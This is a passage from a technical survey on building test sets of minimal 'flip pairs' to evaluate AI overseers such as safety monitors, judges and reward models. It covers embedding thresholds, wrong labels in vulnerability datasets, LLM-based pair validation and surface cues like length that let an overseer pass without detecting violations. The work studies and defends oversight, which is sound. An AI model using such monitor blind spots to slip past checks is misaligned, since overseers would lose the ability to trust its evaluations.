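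Most software receives the unmatched kind of data. Frias also audited a deployed program that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original, and accepts it if their cosine similarity is at least 0.60. One test instruction was to withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a cosine similarity of 0.9608, so the program accepted the rewrite. It accepted all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, the lowest of which scored 0.832. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because even the best threshold chosen using the correct answers had a balanced accuracy of no more than 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

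With only ten pairs in each cell, most of the audit's individual results for meaning are compatible with chance, and the pattern across encoders is better supported than any one figure. One model wrote the texts, which are short instructions about software and clinical work, and one annotator assigned the labels. None of the pairs are meant for testing an overseer, so the design and the direction of the effect apply to mining, but the exact values may not.

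### How much meaning embeddings do capture

The same audit contains the best evidence in favor of embeddings. The two strongest configurations, which used the encoders bge and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at separating closely worded reversals from equally closely worded paraphrases. The program Frias audited used a different encoder, which stayed near chance when overlap was fixed. So the common belief that embeddings cannot represent negation is too strong, and some of the evidence for it may come from unmatched comparisons.

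Embeddings are also good at the coarser task of finding texts on the same subject. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) compared short dialogue continuations with a paraphrase and with an unrelated continuation of similar length. The original was closer to its paraphrase in 77 of 78 cases, with an average cosine of 0.861 for paraphrases and 0.654 for unrelated continuations. A miner uses embeddings to reduce billions of possible pairs to a few thousand about the same thing.

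A larger test gave less encouraging results for fine distinctions. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) used 900 pairs from PAWS-X, a collection of similar-looking sentence pairs, made by scrambling words, that may or may not share a meaning. Deng matched the paraphrases and non-paraphrases for word overlap and tested 19 encoders. The best reached an AUROC of 0.70, and most scored between 0.55 and 0.65. On duplicate questions from Quora, also matched for overlap, three of the encoders reached 0.81 to 0.83. The kind of change seems to matter a great deal, and encoders have particular trouble when the same words appear in a different order.

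Part of the reason is that an encoder compresses each text separately, so what it keeps can't depend on which details matter for the comparison. Deng also gave language models both sentences together and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. This scored 0.90 to 0.96 for recent models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some ready-made models that process pairs jointly did as well, such as BGE-reranker-large at 0.94. Others, trained to rank search results by relevance, scored no better than embeddings.

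This suggests mining in two steps. An embedding search finds candidates, then a model that reads both texts sorts them into reversals and paraphrases. A tester should first try the sorting model on pairs with known answers, since reading both texts together doesn't guarantee that it will sort them correctly. A sorting model that resembles the overseer may also throw out the pairs the overseer would fail, which is the risk described in the previous section.

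Training can make an encoder more sensitive to word order and negation, but in two studies it also made retrieval worse. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders to separate sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". A standard measure of retrieval quality fell by 8 to 9% for three of them and by 40% for the fourth. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on examples of negation and hedging. Its average score on negation benchmarks rose from 32 to 54, but its retrieval score fell from 43 to 36.

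For mining flip pairs, such training is partly counterproductive. Truong and colleagues compared sentences with "Global warming is real":

| Sentence | Ordinary encoder | Negation-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| There is no doubt that global warming is real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the ordinary encoder keeps the contradiction and drops the agreement, and the negation-trained encoder does the reverse. A tester could therefore use an ordinary encoder to look for flip pairs and a negation-trained one to look for same-verdict pairs. No published study appears to have tried this for overseers.

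### The skew towards small edits

A high threshold favours pairs that share most of their words. Among flip pairs, these are reversals a writer can make with a small edit, such as adding "not", replacing "must" with "should", or changing a number. Suppose an archive of agent reports contains 100 reversals, of which 40 change one word and 60 rewrite the sentence. If the threshold admits 80% of the one-word reversals and 5% of the rewrites, the search returns 32 one-word reversals and three rewrites. One-word changes then make up 91% of the reversals in the test, compared with 40% in the archive.

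Some small edits are harder to detect by embedding similarity than others. For the program that Frias audited, the table gives the AUROC for separating faithful rewrites from each kind of altered instruction, both in the set Frias already had and in one written separately. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the altered instructions tend to have a higher cosine similarity than the faithful rewrites.

| Change to the instruction | Existing set | Separately written set |
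|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Weakened obligations and changed quantities nearly always scored higher than faithful rewrites, so a high threshold would select them first. Negations scored much closer to the rewrites, although negation is the usual example of what embeddings miss. The comparison uses only 15 faithful rewrites across both sets, and another encoder could give a different order. Still, a test mined this way will probably overrepresent changes to modal verbs and numbers.

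Contradictory statements that people write independently tend to have less similar embeddings. *Privacy Washing* (2026) searched privacy policies for statements that contradict each other. Its confirmed contradictions clustered towards the low end of the similarity range it examined, so a stricter threshold would have missed many of them. A company that promises in one section not to share data and describes its advertising partners in another has no reason to repeat its wording, and neither does an agent that reports a violation in its own way.

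A high threshold also discards the same-verdict pairs that would test an overseer hardest, those in which one sentence paraphrases the other. *CREDENCE* (2026), which looks for redundant claims, found that raising the threshold from 0.92 to 0.95 lost even obvious paraphrases such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y". The remaining pairs mostly differ only in punctuation, spelling or a single synonym. An overseer that gives the same verdict on both versions in those pairs could still change its verdict when someone rewrites the whole sentence.

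Length also skews the selection. The negation that *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* reports at a cosine of 0.98 is in a sentence of about 50 words, and the effect is strongest for small changes within larger blocks of text. Two 40-step agent logs could differ in several decisive lines and still count as near-duplicates, while two short reports with one decisive difference might not. Shared templates can have the same effect. In one dataset, Kulkarni and colleagues took the tenth of cache matches with the closest embeddings and had a language model assess whether the cached answer would serve the new query. The model judged that it would in only 8.9% of cases, which the team traced to long prompts that put different contents in the same template.

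In terms of Frias's design, a high threshold fills the close-wording column and leaves the distant one nearly empty. That is acceptable if the tester reports it and draws the flip pairs and same-verdict pairs from the same range of word overlap. If the ranges differ, the results can mislead. Suppose the same-verdict pairs come from a script that adds typos, which barely changes the wording, and the flip pairs come from a loose search with a threshold of 0.5, which returns pairs with completely different wording. An overseer that responds only to wording could then keep its verdict on the same-verdict pairs and change it on the flip pairs, as if it were responding to meaning. The tester can detect this by recording the word overlap of every pair and comparing the two kinds only within the same range of overlap.

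### Checking a threshold against known pairs

No threshold value has a fixed meaning, so the tester has to measure what a threshold selects in the data at hand, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of pairs above the threshold that are the kind the tester wants, and recall is the share of all wanted pairs that are above the threshold.

Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, wanted to remove AI-generated images that copied a real training photograph. They had no labelled copies, so they used real photographs of the same lesion as a stand-in. Doctors had photographed many lesions more than once, and the records showed which photographs belonged together. Among 117,751 pairs of real photographs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, 776 showed the same lesion.

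| Threshold | Pairs at or above it | Same lesion | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 117,751 | 776 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 0.93 | 9,494 | 427 | 4.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.95 | 639 | 229 | 35.8% | 29.5% |
| 0.97 | 80 | 77 | 96.2% | 9.9% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0.8% |

Even at a similarity threshold of 0.90, more than 99% of the pairs show different lesions. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 increases precision from 36% to 96% but discards two thirds of the true matches that remained at 0.95. Nobody could have predicted this range from the cosine alone, and it would change with a different encoder or different images.

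The recall column overstates recall because the team did not list pairs below 0.90, so any same-lesion pairs below that are missing from the count. The 100% in the top row is true by construction. *Privacy Washing* has the same problem below 0.50, where it judged no pairs. To estimate recall properly, a tester has to label some pairs below any threshold under consideration.

When the data contains no record like the lesion numbers, people can label a sample. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026), in *Epstein Files Engine*, did this for a tool that The New York Times used to find duplicate pages among some 2.7 million. The tool's similarity score combines a text embedding with a fingerprint of the page image. The team matched each page with its nearest neighbour, split the matches into four bands by similarity, and labelled 400 of them, with extra pairs from the bands next to the threshold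 of 0.92.

The sample overrepresents some similarity bands, so these estimates weight each band by its true size. About 64% of the 82,417 matches at or above 0.97 were duplicates, or roughly 53,000. Of the 547,899 matches between 0.92 and 0.97, 22.5% were duplicates, or roughly 123,000. That gives 176,000 duplicates among 630,000 matches, a precision of 28%. Recall was 86%, though with 400 labels the plausible range was 69% to 100%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would have increased precision to 64% and cut recall to 26%.

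Which pairs count as correct depends on the purpose. The newspaper's false matches included the same page with different redactions and the same form filled in on different dates. Those were errors when looking for duplicates, but they would be useful when mining for minimal pairs. The best threshold also depends on the purpose. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) suggests a range as low as 0.5 to 0.6 for finding reworded versions of test problems in training data.

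An overseer test needs minimal flip pairs. Annotators should identify these in samples from several cosine similarity bands, without seeing the similarity scores. They should also record the kind of change in each pair, because a threshold that looks precise overall may be precise only for pairs in which a number changed. Annotators will also find wrong labels, which are concentrated among near-copies with different labels.

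The check has to be repeated when the source of the texts changes. Frias tried to repair the instruction checker by combining cosine and word overlap in one formula. Fitted on the 80 matched pairs, the formula reached a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on Frias's existing instructions. It reached only 0.533 on instructions from a separate writing session, because the faithful rewrites there shared anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their words with the originals.

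## Wrong and undecidable labels among mined pairs

Searching for near-copies with different labels is also a standard way to find labelling mistakes. In *Data Quality Enhancement on the Basis of Diversity with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this search to clean training data for text classifiers. When their model misclassified a text, they looked up the most similar text in the collection. If the two had different labels, they suspected a labelling mistake and had GPT-4o check. Mined flip pairs that an overseer fails are the same kind of pair, but a tester would count them as the overseer's mistakes.

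### How a few wrong labels fill a mined set

Consider all the near-duplicate pairs in a collection with two possible labels. Let $q$ be the share of pairs whose true labels differ, and let $e$ be the chance that any one label is wrong, independently of the others. A pair can end up with different recorded labels in two ways:

- The true labels differ, and the recorded labels are both right or both wrong. This has probability $q[(1-e)^2 + e^2]$.
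- The true labels are the same, and exactly one recorded label is wrong. This has probability $(1-q)\,2e(1-e)$.

Only the first kind are real flip pairs, so their share of the mined set is

$$\frac{q[(1-e)^2 + e^2]}{q[(1-e)^2 + e^2] + (1-q)\,2e(1-e)}$$

Suppose a collection has 10,000 near-duplicate pairs, 5% of its labels are wrong, and the true labels differ in 2% of the pairs. Of the 200 pairs whose true labels differ, 181 also have different recorded labels. Of the other 9,800, 931 have different recorded labels because one of the two is wrong. A search for pairs with different recorded labels returns all 1,112, but the true labels differ in only 16% of them. A flawless overseer would give the same verdict on both sides of the other 931 pairs, so its pair-correct score (the share of pairs on which both verdicts match the recorded labels) would also be 16%.

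| Wrong labels | Real share if q = 2% | Real share if q = 5% | Real share if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 72% | 93% |
| 5% | 16% | 33% | 70% |
| 10% | 9% | 19% | 53% |

Half the mined pairs are real when $q$, the share of near-duplicates that truly differ, equals $2e(1-e)$, which is roughly twice the label error rate $e$. If 5% of labels are wrong, most mined pairs are real only if $q$ is above 9.5%.

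Raising the similarity threshold will usually make this worse, because closer texts are more likely to deserve the same label, while the error rate may not fall. Label-cleaning methods rely on similar texts sharing a label. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) assumes that an item and its nearest neighbours all share one true class with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a single neighbour, $q$ is therefore at most $\delta$. Cleaning works well when $\delta$ is small, but this keeps $q$ small too, and pair mining requires a large $q$.

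Song and colleagues' search of chatbot responses is at the other end of the range. Its threshold was so loose that many of the paired responses probably deserved different grades, so $q$ was high and few pairs seemed mislabelled.

A tester can count how many near-duplicates have different labels, but can't tell from that count how many of the differences are real. In the example, 11.1% of near-duplicates have different labels. If 4% of labels were wrong instead of 5%, the same 11.1% would imply that 34% of the mined pairs were real, about twice as many. Few testers know their label error rate to within a percentage point, so somebody has to read a sample of the mined pairs.

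### When errors are not independent

Annotators' mistakes on near-copies are often correlated. An annotator who overlooks the rule about confirming deletions will mark two similar violations as acceptable. Both labels are wrong, but they agree, so the search never returns the pair. If the correlation between the two errors is $\rho$, the chance that exactly one label is wrong falls to $2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.5, the share of real pairs in the example rises from 16% to 29%. A small drawback is that an annotator who confuses "before" with "after" will swap the labels of a real flip pair, so swapped pairs rise from 0.3% of the real ones to 2.8%.

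The error rate among texts that have near-copies may also differ from the rate in the whole collection. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares duplication with label errors in 16 categories of scanned documents and finds almost no correlation (−0.03). Specifications had the most duplicates (82%) and an error rate of only 3.4%, while letters had few duplicates and an error rate of 31%, plausibly because standardised documents are easy to recognise, whereas annotators confuse letters with memos. This gives some reason to expect fewer errors among texts built from a template. But 16 category averages are weak evidence, and a flip-pair search specifically looks for texts near a boundary in meaning.

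Pairs from a recorded link can have the worst kind of dependence. Many security datasets label a function vulnerable before a security commit and safe after it. If the function was never vulnerable, the two versions still get different labels, so exactly one label must be wrong and the formula above no longer applies. The share of real flip pairs cannot exceed the share of "vulnerable" functions that really were vulnerable, and it is lower if some fixes failed.

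### How many labels are wrong

Several audits have measured that share. Ding and colleagues sampled 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets, including their own PrimeVul, and had annotators study the code, the commit and the public description of the flaw. For BigVul, CrossVul, CVEFixes and DiverseVul, they reused figures from the audit in the DiverseVul paper. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) had two security researchers check 100 functions from each of three datasets, which took more than 150 hours.

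*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used an AI agent to check a far larger set, all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. For each function, the agent rebuilt the old version of the program, tried to trigger the flaw, and ran the same attack on the fixed version.

| Dataset | Truly vulnerable, Ding and colleagues | Truly vulnerable, Risse and colleagues | Confirmed by Zhang and Chen |
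|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 94% | – | – |
| PrimeVul | 86% to 92% | – | 92% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| CVEFixes | 52% | – | – |
| CrossVul | 48% | – | – |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | – | – |
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 40% |
| Devign (CodeXGLUE) | 24% | 47% | – |

The figures in the last column are lower bounds, because the agent left some functions undecided, including 32% of those in DiverseVul. The audits' rankings of the datasets match better than their exact figures. For Devign, Risse and colleagues also cite an earlier audit that put accuracy at 80%. That audit included functions labelled secure, whose labels are more often right, and it counted a function as vulnerable if the function only called a vulnerable one. The results therefore differ partly because the audits define "vulnerable" differently.

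VulnPatchPairs matters most here because it consists of pairs. By Ding and colleagues' standard, about 64% of its "vulnerable" sides are not vulnerable, though with a sample of 50 functions the true figure could be from 50% to 76%. Its creators had found that detectors barely beat chance at telling a flawed function from its patched version, and wrong labels may explain some of that failure. The problem may also extend to other datasets, since *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) lists five paired benchmarks that followed PrimeVul.

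Most of the wrong labels have ordinary causes. One commit to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. The commit added a missing check on the space left in a buffer to one function and only logging calls to the other three. Zhang and Chen's agent triggered an out-of-bounds write in the first function and rejected the labels of the other three. A miner would get one real flip pair from this commit and three pairs that differ only in logging. Risse and colleagues attribute 38% to 66% of the wrong labels in their samples to changes that only accommodated a fix elsewhere. In Devign, over half came from commits that did not fix a security flaw.

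In the extreme case, identical text has both labels. After removing comments and standardizing the spacing, Zhang and Chen found that 2,707 of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable (10.5%) also appeared with a non-vulnerable label. In 2,210 of these cases the conflict was between datasets, so a tester who merges collections to get more pairs will also add contradictory labels.

PrimeVul's 92% is reassuring by comparison, and it shows that a stricter labelling rule can remove most of the errors without manual checks. But the share of sound pairs may be lower, because the agent confirmed a function as vulnerable even if the flaw survived in the fixed version. Both versions in such a pair are vulnerable and should get the same verdict.

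Audits of data about overseers have been less thorough, and their results vary. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three human auditors reviewed cases in which a safety model reported a policy violation but the dataset's label did not. They changed a label only if all three agreed with the model's reasoning, which produced flip rates of 14.7% for the safety dataset BeaverTails and 14.4% for another, ToxicChat. These are not clean error rates, because the audit covered mistakes in one direction only, the auditors saw the model's argument, and the policies it applied may not have been those of the original annotators. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of a safety classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels, such as "safe" labels on some prompts about covert poisoning and planned theft.

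*ATBench* (2026) describes a full human audit of generated agent logs that had already been filtered with rules and language models. The audit changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five logs, but reviewers made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the type of failure, in 129 of the unsafe logs. A tester who wants a separate score for each kind of violation would depend on those finer labels.

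### Missing labels that pass for negative ones

In some collections, including search data, people mark only the positive cases and everything else counts as negative by default. MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, has 8.8 million passages, of which an average of 1.1 are marked relevant per question. Researchers who train search models usually take "hard negatives", which are passages that look relevant but aren't, from the top search results that nobody marked.

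Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, read such passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were "actually positives or highly relevant". One question asked for the name of a test for a ruptured Achilles tendon. The marked passage named the Thompson test, and so did the top unmarked result. Later accounts often drop "or highly relevant". *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026), for instance, gives the figure as the share that are positives. The omission matters because a highly relevant passage may still not answer the question.

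The mistakes were common enough to damage training. Adding unfiltered hard negatives cut the search model's score from 33.3 to 26.0 on a measure that rewards placing a relevant passage near the top. Qu and colleagues then trained a second model that read the question and passage together, and kept as negatives only the passages that this model confidently rejected. With the filtered negatives, the search model's score rose to 36.4.

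Better search can make the problem worse. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (Cai, Ai and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to annotators judging only a small pool of passages picked out by a basic search system. A stronger system finds relevant passages outside that pool, and they all count as negatives. One newer system found 15% more of the relevant passages than an older one, yet a ranking model trained on the newer system's hard negatives did 9% worse. A better search puts more true matches among the top results, so fewer of the apparent differences in mined pairs are real.

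The 70% figure applies to questions and passages, so it can't be carried over to near-identical agent reports, although the same mechanism can affect them. If a company labels only the incidents that someone reported, its "acceptable" logs include every violation that nobody noticed. Searching for acceptable logs that closely resemble a known violation would be a good way to find those unnoticed violations.

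### Pairs that the text cannot decide

A careful annotator can correct a wrong label but cannot settle an undecidable pair from the text alone. Risse and colleagues measured how common undecidable cases are in code. After discarding the wrong labels, they had 151 truly vulnerable functions, and they found that a reader could not establish the flaw in any of them from the function alone.

One of these functions, from a machine-learning library, divides by a number called `num_splits`. If another part of the program calls it with zero, the program crashes. There is no flaw if every caller checks for zero first, but the function's code doesn't show whether they do. About half of the 151 depended on what another function does, and most of the rest on the values that callers pass in.

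The "secure" label is no more reliable. Risse and colleagues took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent, for each one, a reasonable program in which it would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82. A reader given only one of those 82 functions couldn't have known that its label was right, though the label may still be right for the original program. Context may also explain why some identical functions have both labels, since a function can be dangerous in one project and harmless in another.

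A pair may still be useful when neither side is decidable alone. If the newer version of the function rejects zero and the older one doesn't, a reader can tell which is safer without seeing any callers. An overseer that compares the two sides could therefore be tested fairly on such a pair. An overseer that must label each side separately as "vulnerable" or "secure" would have to guess about the callers. Similarly, a report that an agent deleted a backup before the user confirmed looks worse than a report that the agent waited, even if an earlier message made both acceptable.

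Risse and colleagues suggest remedies that also apply to overseers that give separate verdicts. The tester can supply the missing context, such as the whole code repository or conversation, but this makes the texts longer, and two long logs may no longer be near-identical. The overseer can instead state the condition under which a text would be a violation, and the tester can check whether the condition held. The tester can also let the overseer abstain. That would leave almost nothing to score for isolated functions, but may leave more for agent reports.

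Annotators need a way to tell undecidable pairs from wrong labels, since both show up as disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers one for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Several annotators label each item and explain their choice, and the researchers then collect judgments on whether each explained label is valid. An invalid label is an error, but if two different labels are both valid, the disagreement is legitimate. With mined pairs, an annotator could also label each side twice, first with only what the overseer will see and then with the full record. If the answer changes, the pair was undecidable for the overseer.

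### Asking a language model to check the pairs

Reading thousands of pairs is slow, so the obvious shortcut is to have a language model do it. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* reports the best test of this so far, on grammar pairs. It counts a label as bad when at most half of the human judges chose the intended sentence. By that criterion, 19 English pairs (5.5%) and 112 Quebec French pairs (6.6%) had bad labels.

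When three models had to choose the better sentence in each English pair, their choices matched the human majority 93.7% to 95.3% of the time. A panel of five people scored 93.4%. Yet the models caught only 9% to 20% of the bad labels, while a single human judge caught 47%.

A validator can agree with people on most pairs and still catch few bad labels, because most of the labels were right. One that approved every pair unread would agree with people on about 95% of them and catch no bad labels. The English detection rates are rough because they rest on only 19 bad pairs. The models did better in French, catching 38% to 46% of the bad labels, compared with 50% for one person. When asked to rate each sentence separately, the models caught more bad labels in both languages, but they also flagged between 5% and 23% of the pairs that people firmly supported.

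Those false alarms fell disproportionately on pairs that the tested models also got wrong. The study tested ten fairly small open language models on the pairs that people supported. Their accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that the main validator flagged than on those it accepted, and the gap appeared for every combination of validator and tested model. Accuracy was also lower on pairs that a single human judge flagged, but by 13.7 points. A likely reason for the difference is that the validator and the tested models learned from similar text and share preferences. In one French pair, 92% of native speakers preferred the intended word, but all seven validation methods flagged the pair and eight of the ten tested models got it wrong.

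Deleting flagged pairs therefore raises scores without any model improving. If a validator removes a share $f$ of the valid pairs, and the tested model's accuracy is $g$ points lower on those than on the rest, the score rises by $f \times g$. Removing a fifth of the pairs with a gap of 19 points adds 3.8 points. In the study, filtering added 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. Part of that gain was legitimate, because some deleted pairs had bad labels. But in French, only 85 of the 426 pairs the filter deleted had bad labels, and it kept 27 other pairs that did. A repeat of the study in Dutch found a smaller gap of 13.4 points and a gain of 1.6 points.

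The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, with at most two of the 45 pairs swapping order. Filtering this way may therefore do little harm when a tester only wants to choose the better of two overseers. But it inflates the absolute score, which a tester needs when deciding whether an overseer is good enough to deploy.

Nobody appears to have repeated this test on pairs for overseers, where the proportion of bad labels could be far higher. Suppose a validator rejects 40% of the false pairs and 5% of the real ones, close to the models' rates in French when they had to choose a sentence. It would keep 172 of the 181 real pairs in the mined set and 559 of the 931 false ones, raising the share of real pairs from 16% to only 24%.

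Language models can still help. The filter in *RocketQA* worked well because it was used for training, where losing some difficult but valid examples does little harm. Zhang and Chen's agent was a language model, Claude Opus 5.0, but it had to produce a crash or other observable failure instead of an opinion, and it could leave a case undecided. Two of the researchers reviewed 581 cases without knowing the agent's decisions, and they agreed with at least 90% of those decisions in every group. The agent took about 20 minutes per function, and the work cost $60,000 in total, or less than two dollars per function.

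Some labels for agent logs would allow similar checks. Timestamps can show whether a deletion came before a confirmation, and a replay can show whether a program quit before its tests ran. There is usually no such test for whether a reply is harmful or a summary is fair. For those pairs, a model can still decide what people read first, as long as people read the pairs it flags before any are deleted and also read a random sample of the pairs it passes. The tester can also use the sample to correct the overseer's score for the bad pairs that remain.

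## Surface cues and label leakage that separate the two sides

A flip pair with two correct labels can still be easy for the wrong reason. If the sides also differ in length, style or origin, an overseer can get both right from that difference alone. Pairs mined from security fixes are especially prone to this, because most fixes add code. In this invented C example, the fix is one extra line:

```
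Before the fix                     After the fix

int get(int *a, int n, int i)      int get(int *a, int n, int i)
{                                  {
    return a[i];                       if (i < 0 || i >= n) return -1;
}                                      return a[i];
                                   }
```

The first version returns whatever is in memory at position `i`, even when the list has no position `i`. The second version first checks that the position exists. Someone who has never read C could pick out the vulnerable version by guessing that it is the shorter one.

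### When the shorter side is usually the vulnerable one

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Maciej Cichoń and Bartłomiej Dmitruk measured how well that guess works. They pooled 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, ARVO (an archive of reproduced flaws), and their own search of security commits, then analysed 1,000 of the pairs closely. The fixed function is longer in 87.5% of those 1,000.

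They compared the length rule with two kinds of trained classifier, a word-count baseline (tf-idf) and a linear probe. The baseline counts the names and symbols in a function, ignoring their order and giving more weight to rarer ones. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads the function. They trained probes for 67 language models. Each method's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the vulnerable function above the fixed version, so guessing gives 50%.

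| Pairs | Number | "Shorter is vulnerable" | Word counts | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 87.5% | 73% | 76% to 83% |
| Lengths within 5% of each other | 564 | 78% or more (calculated below) | 64% | 72% to 83%, median 78% |
| Fix removed code | 125 | 0% | 45% | 41% to 64%, median 55% |

On all pairs, a rule that does not use the content of the code scores higher than the best probe, although the probes' scores look good on their own. The rule scores 91% according to the main text and 87.5% according to an appendix, and it beats the best probe by either figure. The appendix figure matches the count of longer fixes.

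The length-matched pairs are meant to control for length. The probes keep most of their accuracy on these pairs and the word counts don't, which Cichoń and Dmitruk read as a sign that the probes use content that length cannot explain. But the matching is weaker than it looks. The abstract gives length a score of 50% on these pairs, which does not fit the other counts. Only 125 of the 1,000 pairs have a longer vulnerable side. Even if all 125 were among the 564 length-matched pairs, the vulnerable side would be shorter in the other 439, or 78%. Ranking within a pair depends only on which side scores higher, so a difference of two or three characters is enough to separate the sides if the vulnerable one is nearly always shorter.

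The probes' scores track length less closely than the word counts' scores do, which is better evidence that the probes do more than measure length. The correlation between a pair's length ratio and its score difference is −0.33 for the probes and −0.59 for the word counts. On the 125 pairs in which the fix removed code, a method that used only length would get almost all of them wrong, while the median probe gets 55% right. That is still close to chance, so whatever the probes learned does not carry over to fixes that delete code. The researchers conclude that the probes depend on code that fixes add. They trained every probe on the full mix of pairs, so nobody knows what a probe trained only on matched pairs would learn.

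A probe shows what information a model's internals contain, but the model may not use that information. The models' own verdicts on these pairs were much closer to chance, as the next section describes.

How easily an overseer can exploit length depends on how the tester uses the overseer. A monitor that is shown one function at a time can't compare its length with that of the other function in the pair. If the monitor flagged every function under 300 tokens, it would give the same verdict to both sides of a pair with 100 and 120 tokens. A judge that is shown both sides can exploit length more easily, and so can a reward model if the tester compares its scores for the two sides. A reward model that gave the longer function in each pair a slightly higher score would rank 87.5% of these pairs correctly without detecting any flaws.

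### Hiding the part that should decide

Researchers have long looked for surface cues by hiding the part of the input that should determine the answer. Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak each led a 2018 study that did this for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The task should require both sentences, but classifiers that both teams trained on the second sentence alone often did better than always guessing the most common label. The people who wrote the sentences had left traces of the label in their wording, such as a negation in a sentence written to contradict.

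Such a test is called a partial-input baseline. Schuster and colleagues' claims-only classifier for VitaminC is another example. A score above chance proves that the visible part contains a cue. A score at chance doesn't rule out cues, because a stronger classifier might find one in the visible part, and the hidden part may have cues of its own.

For the backup reports, the tester would delete "before the user confirmed" and "after the user confirmed" and train a classifier on the remaining text. In clean pairs, both sides then read "I deleted the backup", so the classifier has nothing to learn. If the violations also contain apologies, the classifier will use them to tell the two sides apart.

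The same method works on an already trained overseer. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) compared reward models' scores before and after removing parts of worked problems. Removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing steps of the solution. Such a reward model may be scoring how coherent the solution looks, so it could do badly on flip pairs in which the question changes and the answer stays the same.

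*Poolwise* (2026) tested whether reward models score a response higher with its original prompt than with random ones, and replaced the response with a fixed reply to check whether the prompt alone was enough. The original prompt won 94% to 97% of the time with the real response, but only 19% to 21% of the time with the fixed reply, which was chance. So these models do respond to whether prompt and response belong together, at least when the alternative is a random prompt. Against closely related prompts, two of the seven models still favoured the original well above chance with the fixed reply, so for those two the prompt alone helped identify the original.

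Prompts also affect absolute scores. When *Poolwise* split 356 prompts at the median length, the average reward was lower for the longer half with every released model it tested, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. An embedding search can pair responses to different prompts, so if violations tend to come from longer prompts, a reward cut-off will look better at catching them than it is.

### A procedure for finding cues

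Before scoring an overseer, the tester can check the pairs for cues in five steps.

1. Try one feature at a time. For each feature, count the pairs in which the violation has more of it than the acceptable side. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks; hedges, digits and apologies are as easy to count. A share far from 50% in either direction is a cue. With 200 pairs, anything from 43% to 57% is compatible with chance, and about one harmless feature in 20 will land outside that range by luck.

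2. Train a weak classifier on single sides. It sees one text without its partner and predicts the label from word counts, ideally after the tester has removed the words that ought to decide. Success means that an overseer giving separate verdicts could use the same cue.

3. Train a classifier on the difference between the sides. This finds cues that appear only in comparison, such as being the shorter of two functions.

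4. Match on the cue. Keep pairs whose sides are close on it, and balance the direction as well, so that the violation is the longer side as often as the shorter.

5. Set aside the pairs in which the cue points the wrong way, and score the overseer on them separately.

For the third step, let $f(x)$ be a list of features of a text $x$, such as its word counts and length. A suitable classifier is

$$p(x_1 \text{ is the violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (f(x_1) - f(x_2))}}$$

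where training sets the weights $w$. Anything the two sides share cancels in the subtraction. The formula has no constant term, so swapping the sides turns $p$ into $1 - p$ and the order of presentation can't help.

The tester has to evaluate this classifier on pairs it was not trained on, and related pairs must stay together. Suppose one project has 30 fixes that all insert the same line. If 24 of them are in the training set and six in the test set, the classifier will score well on those six by detecting a habit of that one project. Cichoń and Dmitruk divided their data into folds, each serving once as the test set, and kept all pairs from a project in the same fold. For agent logs, the natural groups to keep together are the task and the agent. Cichoń and Dmitruk also retrained the classifier with shuffled labels, and it scored 42% to 50%. A score clearly above 50% would have meant that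 information was leaking between folds.

Balancing the direction discards many pairs. With 875 pairs pointing one way and 125 the other, a balanced set can hold at most 250 of the 1,000. A strict length match would also remove many ordinary fixes like the one in the C example, where the extra line that makes the function safe also makes it longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes a similar point about training, where suppressing length across the board can remove informative content.

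The wrong-way subset avoids some of this cost, because the tester can keep every pair and report two scores. Suppose an overseer ranks 160 of 200 mined pairs correctly, and the violation is the longer side in 150 of them:

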